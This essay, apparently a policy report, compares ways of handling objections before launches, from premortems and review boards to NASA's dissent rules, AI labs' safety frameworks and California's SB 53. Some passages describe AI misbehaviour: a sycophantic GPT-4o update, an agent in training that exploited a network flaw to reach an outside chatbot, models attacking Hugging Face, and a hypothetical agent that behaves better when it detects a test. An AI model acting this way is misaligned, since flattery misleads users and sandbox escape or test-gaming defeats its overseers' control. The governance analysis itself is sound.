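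Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes judging review methods by calibration, meaning how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a team is 90% sure that its launch will succeed, and launches like it succeed 60% of the time. A premortem that lowers the team's confidence to 60% has helped, but one that lowers it to 30% leaves it as far from the actual success rate as before.

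Lower confidence may also fail to change what people do. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. The premortem made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but they did no more to improve their results. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck. A product team might similarly list many ways that users could misuse the product but leave out the tests that the team skipped. The participants worked alone, though, and colleagues might challenge such excuses.

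Two tests came closer to measuring results. In the first, which Collins also describes, Gallop and colleagues asked 101 experienced program managers and engineers to find the risks in a plan to put a new fuse on a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that an expert panel judged both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the serious problems that the real project had missed. In the second, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half planned with a premortem and half with the standard military method. The teams committed fewer fouls when they used premortems, and they took no longer. A premortem takes about an hour, and these two results are a good enough reason to try it.

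### Review boards

An institutional review board can refuse to let a study begin, which gives its objections more force than a devil's advocate's. But boards often disagree with each other. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) needed approval at 43 Veterans Affairs sites in the United States for one observational study, designed to qualify for a quick review under the federal rules. Ten sites gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

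Boards may have good reasons to disagree, since a study that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another with sicker patients. But such differences hardly explain why one board would exempt a low-risk study from review while another would reject the same study as too dangerous. When a board objects, researchers can't easily tell whether the problem is their study or the particular board that reviewed it.

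Whether boards protect people is even less clear. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found plenty about inconsistency but little about whether the boards made participants safer. The Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit for Congress, reported that the US health department oversees about 2,300 boards but inspects few of them. One of its agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. According to Penn Medicine, the auditors found that regulators hadn't assessed the boards' effectiveness largely because they hadn't worked out how. In October 2023, a committee that advises the health secretary approved recommendations on how to measure effectiveness (SACHRP, 2023).

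Measuring how much ethics review reduces harm is difficult, partly because serious harm is rare. Suppose 2 in 10,000 participants suffer a preventable injury without review, and review halves that rate. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need over 200,000 people in reviewed studies and as many in unreviewed ones, and no ethics board would approve the unreviewed group.

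Counting injuries would also not show whether participants gave informed consent. Researchers could partly measure this by asking participants afterwards what they thought they had agreed to.

### Making researchers answer before they get the money

In 2020, Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to examine the long-range effects of AI research on society, which ordinary review boards leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. Researchers who apply for a grant also write a short statement of the harm their project could do to society and how they will reduce it. After the funding program chooses its preferred proposals, at least two professors from different fields read each one. The program doesn't release the money until the researchers have completed the review, though it still makes the final decision.

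In that year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41. The panel aims to improve projects and treats rejection as a last resort, so the lack of rejections does not necessarily mean that its review is a formality.

In reviewing a large proposal for AI tutors, the panel noticed that a tutor trained to keep students engaged might concentrate on those least likely to drop out and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The panel raised this objection to the engagement metric before anyone had built the product. In response, the researchers promised to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project. After the panel asked whose data they would use, they also promised to test the tutors with diverse groups.

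Another team wanted to detect workers' stress with sensors, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. After discussing this with the panel, the team promised to explain the privacy protections in all its papers. The panel accepted this, although an employer who wants to spy on staff can ignore the papers.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%, so the true share could be well under half. The survey also had no comparison group, and some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

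The interview results were less favorable. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific part of their project that had changed, including one whose team was considering reorganizing its research around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to have an effect. Another said it was too late to change anything because the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

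Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute that runs the grant program, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. The panel discussed bias in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These later figures don't measure whether the projects went on to do less harm. One team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realized that its tool could help someone design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered, and the team consulted policymakers and industry before returning for more advice.

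AI conferences raise ethical concerns much later, when the research is finished. At the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. In 217 of them, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on possible harms. In the other 76, or 17%, they had changed the methods or procedures that raised the concern.

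Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then abandoned those concessions after the paper was rejected, when any who had conceded only for the score no longer had a reason to follow through.

Stanford's 58% and the conference's 17% aren't directly comparable, because the 58% is based on what researchers said about themselves, while Nishi and colleagues compared the papers. A fairer comparison with the 17% is the 25% of researchers (four of 16) who could name a specific change, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The conference figure also leaves out papers that reviewers accepted after changes and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Early review is still probably the better choice, because it happens while researchers can still ask for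 consent to collect data.

### A table with a row for what nobody measured

Doctors who write treatment guidelines face a similar problem, because they may have a number for a drug's effect on survival but none for how much patients dislike it. Many of them use GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. Its Evidence to Decision tables give each consideration its own row. A panel judges how large the benefits and harms are, how certain the evidence is, how much patients differ in what they value, and what the treatment costs. It also judges the effect on health inequality, whether the people affected would accept the treatment, and whether it is feasible. Each row has space for the evidence and for the panel's judgment, which can be "don't know".

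The panel makes a strong or conditional recommendation for or against the treatment and explains why, instead of adding up the rows. This avoids the problem Cordes saw in combining efficiency and fairness into one total, because readers can see which judgment decided the recommendation.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember everything users have ever told it and to bring it up in later conversations. In a two-week A/B test, 3% more users came back. Two of six testers say that the chatbot mentioned old troubles in a way that made them feel watched. An employee also objects that people who confided in the chatbot last year never agreed to this. A table in the style of GRADE might look like this:

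| Question | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the benefit? | 3% more users returned | Small; high certainty about return visits, low certainty that users are better off |
| How large is the harm? | Two of six testers felt watched; nobody has asked users | Don't know; very low certainty |
| Do users value the same things? | Some want a chatbot that knows them, and others don't | Probably varies a lot |
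| Who would be worst affected? | People who have discussed illness, grief or divorce | Probably people who are already vulnerable |
| Would the people affected accept it? | Users never agreed to this use of old conversations | Not without being asked |
| Is there a feasible alternative? | Ask each user first, at a cost of three weeks' work | Yes |
| Decision | | Don't turn it on for everyone; offer it to users who choose it, and survey them after a month |

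The managers still see the "don't know" about harm when they reach the last row. An ordinary launch page would probably have omitted the harm, making it look as if there were none. The survey can check the testers' prediction, at least for users who choose the feature. Asking permission answers the employee's objection.

Managers could still fill in every row and then do what they already intended. The 3% may also get more attention than anything else in the table, because it's the only result with a meaningful number. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest writing "slightly more users returned" instead, so that all the rows are in words. This would be less precise, so the full result should stay available to anyone who wants it. Most research on GRADE's tables seems to concern whether panels find them useful, and it doesn't show that patients do better when a panel has used one.

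### NASA's rules after Columbia

In January 2003, seventeen years after NASA lost Challenger, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't get them, and the shuttle broke apart on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as they had with Challenger.

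The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, but have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, which must all agree before a program manager accepts a serious safety risk. If the risk is to people, they or their representative must also consent. The consent requirement addresses an objection of principle that someone could have raised before the Challenger launch, which was that the astronauts didn't know about the O-ring problem.

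NASA also has a procedure for formal dissent. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or ask for a review at a higher level. For a review, the dissenter and the manager write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. Because they share one document, the manager can't reduce the objection to "some engineers had concerns".

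In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. This is one of the few documented cases in which a decision-maker overruled a clear objection and no disaster followed. The objectors may still have been right about the odds, since most risky launches end well.

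The 22 safe shuttle flights after the Columbia accident are weak evidence that the new rules worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about two in three. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, and those changes could explain the record too.

### Which methods to use, and how to test them

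The evidence supports collecting opinions before people hear each other's, sharing what the testers found with everyone who will decide, and preferring a sincere objector to an assigned one. These habits take little effort. Premortems are worth an hour. Making researchers answer objections before they receive funding is promising, mainly because they can still change their plans, but nobody has shown that it reduces harm. NASA's rules and GRADE's tables are sensible, but almost nobody has tested their results.

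Few of these studies measured whether people made better decisions. Those that did used pilots with a fixed number of good points, a torpedo project whose problems were already known, or cadets in field exercises. In many of the others, a method would count as successful if it made a meeting longer and its members less confident.

A company could better test a new kind of review by choosing at random which launches go through it. Suppose the company now has to withdraw 10% of its launches, and the new review would cut that to 5%. The company would need about 430 launches in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company the size of Microsoft could manage that, but OpenAI, at five major model updates a year, would need more than 170 years.

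An AI company could instead plant faults by training some versions of a model to flatter users or hide mistakes. It would mix these with sound versions and give them all to review teams that use different methods. After a few dozen versions, it would have a rough idea of how often each method caught a bad version and how often it delayed a good one. A manager needs both rates to decide how much a tester's unease should count. This wouldn't work for objections of principle, because people disagree about what is wrong and the company would have no agreed answers to score the reviewers against.

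## Review rules at AI companies and in law

A company must decide who can act on its testers' warnings, even if it knows exactly how often the testers are right. Written review rules differ mainly on five questions: who may object, who may block a release, which side has to prove its case, whether the objector gets a written answer, and who outside the organization finds out. AI companies answer these questions in detail for catastrophes such as biological attacks, but much more vaguely for problems such as a chatbot that flatters people.

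### OpenAI's promise about testers' impressions

On May 2, 2025, a week after launching the GPT-4o update that its testers had disliked, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems would become grounds for stopping a release until OpenAI resolved them. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and promised to describe the known limitations of even small updates.

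The promise doesn't specify how many testers must share a worry, who decides whether it is serious enough, or whether that person must explain a decision to launch anyway. It also leaves the burden of proof unclear. If personality problems now block launches as safety problems do, the product team should have to show that the model behaves well. But a manager could also read the promise to mean that a tester's worry counts only once somebody has confirmed it. Under that reading, OpenAI would still have launched the flattering update.

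OpenAI has kept part of the promise. Its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included tests for sycophancy, and a poor score for truthfulness helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company doesn't seem to have publicly described stopping a launch because testers disliked a model that did well on every metric.

That doesn't prove OpenAI broke the promise. Its staff may have quietly fixed such a model before launch, or no such model may have come up. The company could clear this up by publishing, with each release, how many testers objected and what it did in response.

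### The path of a recommendation at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out nine days before the company began rolling out the flattering update. The framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

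Sycophancy is far below that threshold. An earlier version listed persuasion, but OpenAI removed it because it didn't meet the criteria, and said it would handle the risk through other policies. The company studies some dangers that it can't yet measure well and may tighten its safeguards because of them, but it sets no thresholds for them. This makes sense because a threshold is useless without a test, but it also means that the strictest rules don't apply to a danger until it can be measured.

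Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests for dangerous capabilities. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff also report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

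The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The Safety Advisory Group therefore has about as much formal power as the FDA's outside advisers, and less independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, whose decision is final within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, so that the group can't "filibuster" a launch by never finishing its review. But a member who objects has to persuade the same people who decide whether to reappoint her.

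The burden of proof is on whoever wants to release the model, at least for these dangers. A model with high capabilities can't be released until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe.

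Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so an engineer with a concern can find out whether the group shared it. OpenAI must investigate reported breaches as appropriate, but the framework doesn't require it to answer the engineer in writing.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The clause is reasonable because a company that holds back alone may not protect anyone. But a product team can also use it to argue that a competitor has made caution pointless.

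By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from when the dangers were theoretical. Axios also reported that the company had lost several people whose jobs included raising concerns, among them its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Its threshold, a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is much lower than the first framework's. It also covers loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

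Its most useful addition is a written justification. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If the justification is that a model can't carry out a long cyberattack without help, and a customer then sees it do so, the decision needs another look under the company's own document. Managers also can't easily change their reasons afterwards. But they don't have to reply to the people who disagreed with the decision, and they consult outside experts only "as available and appropriate".

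The rules on manipulation are still tentative. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for election campaigns, which no laboratory test can reproduce, but it means people will be using the product before the evidence is available.

In 2026 OpenAI also began requiring reviews well before launch, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese), a model now goes through three stages: research in isolation, use by employees, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release. Reviewing a model before employees use it is an improvement, because at that stage the model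 can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

Reviews can't catch everything, so OpenAI also needs people who can stop a model quickly. On September 20, an AI agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the delay in September came after a person had started checking, and a faster system won't shorten that part unless the person who sees the problem is allowed to give the order or can quickly reach someone who is.

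The new rules also let any employee propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident. If staff disagree about disclosing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

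Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent. In its safety case, the company might argue that the agent won't leak customers' data because it has no permission to open the data and a second AI monitors everything it does. As evidence, the company might report that testers tried 200 times to make the agent steal data, and the monitor caught it 198 times.

An engineer objects that the agent seems to behave better whenever the instructions look like a test. She has three odd transcripts and no statistics. Her objection matters because the safety case depends on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in real work. If the company can't defend that assumption, the agent's 198 catches out of 200 are little evidence of how it behaves in real work. Before an ordinary launch, by contrast, a manager could easily set her objection aside, because 198 out of 200 is a good score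 and three transcripts prove little.

An objection of principle is harder to include. If the company trained the agent on employees' private messages without asking, even a perfect argument that the agent won't leak them doesn't address the employees' complaint. The company would need to add a claim that it had permission to use the messages.

### Rules at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares several developers' catastrophic-risk policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds that the policies differ in detail but share features such as conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight.

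The 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official who decided with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were adequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it now relies more on publishing its reasoning. In August, according to Axios, it cited a 186-page report on its safeguards to explain why it didn't need to pause.

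In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out such goals. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

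METR agreed with Anthropic, and its verdict was a qualitative judgment with no power to block anything. The reason a model is judged safe matters more than the agreement, because it affects whether later models can be expected to be safe too. Safeguards that work for one model may also work for its successor, but any reassurance that rests on a model not being capable enough to do serious harm will disappear as models improve.

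Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. A governance body within the company must find the case adequate. This puts the burden of proof on the developers, but the company judges its own argument.

Microsoft's "sensitive uses" review covers everyday harms as well as catastrophes. A product goes to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply a California police force with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras. Such systems made more mistakes with women and minorities, so police would have wrongly stopped more of them. Outsiders know about this case because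 Smith chose to discuss it, and they can't easily tell how often Microsoft approves a product despite a reviewer's objection.

NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and software would usually decide immediately what the team had to fix. Previously, a team couldn't launch without approval from human reviewers. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones.

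Automation is a sensible way to check whether a new button stores data it shouldn't, and it lets reviewers spend longer on a feature for teenagers. But the software can only assess risks that the questionnaire covers, so it can miss a feature that a human reviewer might have found creepy even though every answer on the form was fine.

### How much outside assessors can see

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent assessors would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first four.

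Several researchers think the access falls well short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

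These limits matter most for qualitative objections. The assessors can examine some of OpenAI's internal models and training processes, so they may well find a technical fault. But under the present rules, an assessor could not have read the Slack channel where OpenAI's staff reportedly discussed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy. Staff who wrote there might have been reluctant to repeat their doubts in a conversation their employer had to know about.

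OpenAI also has some control over when assessors can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for assessors, which include time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. The delay protects the public if the problem is a security hole that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for a judgment that a product is manipulative, since nobody can use that judgment to attack anyone. OpenAI also reviews detailed reports for confidentiality and accuracy before assessors publish them.

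### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. TensorFeed reports that it covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public authorities some power to check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

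The law also protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. A company may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person within the company. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These updates are closer to a written answer than anything OpenAI's frameworks guarantee.

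But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A tester who told the attorney general that a chatbot flattered lonely people would probably not have this protection. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but flattery is usually legal.

The European Union's AI Act addresses everyday ethical concerns more directly by requiring fundamental rights impact assessments. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies and providers of public services that use high-risk AI, and to companies that use it to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. For example, before a city council first uses such software to help decide who gets housing support, it must describe who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will supervise the system and how people can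 complain. It must then notify a regulator. A social worker's objection that tenants won't understand why they were refused belongs in the assessment even if nobody has measured their confusion.

The duty was to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed it to December 2, 2027. It falls on the organization that uses the system, so OpenAI doesn't have to do such an assessment just to release a chatbot. The article that creates the duty doesn't specify how badly the plan must affect people's rights before the council has to abandon it.

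| Rule | Who may object | Who may block | Burden of proof | Answer to the objector | Who sees it outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 promise on model behavior | Expert testers | Not specified | Not specified | Not promised | Nobody, unless OpenAI describes it |
| OpenAI's frameworks for catastrophic risk | Advisory group; any employee, about breaches | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | On whoever wants to release the model | Not promised | Regulators; the public, in summary |
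| SB 53's whistleblower rules | Staff who handle serious safety risks | Nobody, through a report alone | On the company, once the employee links a punishment to the report | Monthly updates after anonymous reports to large developers | Authorities, if the employee contacts them |
| EU rights assessments, from December 2027 | Nobody has a specific right to | The organization using the system | The organization must describe the risks | Not required | A regulator |

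### Thresholds and vetoes

The main criticism of these rules is that they are strict about catastrophes but leave other harms to managers' discretion. Even if a single release had caused all of the nearly 50 mental health crises that The New York Times found among ChatGPT users, the harm would have been below the thresholds in both of OpenAI's frameworks and in SB 53. The harm from a product that made a million people slightly lonelier would also be below them. Objections of principle are even less likely to meet a threshold, because a practice such as using people's conversations without permission may not injure anyone.

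OpenAI justifies its high threshold by saying that the worst dangers should get attention in proportion to their size. A committee that reviews a chatbot's tone has less time to review the risk of biological weapons, and the company has other policies for lesser harms. These are good reasons to keep the advisory group's job narrow, but they don't explain why the process for lesser harms should have no named decision-maker and no duty to reply.

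Some critics would let anyone concerned veto a release. Suppose ten people review each update, and each wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones. If they judge independently and any one of them can block an update, they will block about 40% of the harmless ones. Few companies could work that way, and users would lose a lot of good products.

Requiring two objectors makes a big difference. Suppose each reviewer also spots 30% of harmful updates, and 100 of the company's 2,000 updates are harmful:

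| Rule | Harmful updates blocked, of 100 | Harmless updates blocked, of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can block | 97 | 762 |
| Two reviewers must object | 85 | 164 |

The single veto stops 12 more harmful updates but delays about 600 more harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if releasing a harmful update is at least about 50 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but probably isn't of one with an irritating tone. Real reviewers talk to each other and share blind spots, so a second objection is weaker evidence than these figures assume.

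A veto can also be temporary. One tester could have the right to delay a launch for a week. During that week, a named manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date would have to investigate and reply in writing. If the tester were still unconvinced, someone more senior would decide, and an outside assessor could read both sides' arguments. A week would have been long enough to test the new GPT-4o for flattery. A false alarm would delay the product by only a week, but if false alarms came before every launch, the company would have to limit how often each person could use the right.

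A week's investigation may not turn up anything new about an objection of principle. A company can instead decide in advance which acts need permission, such as reading private messages or experimenting on people's moods, and require proof of it before launch. Employees would still argue about which acts belong on the list, but they could do so before a team had spent six months building a product that depended on the answer.
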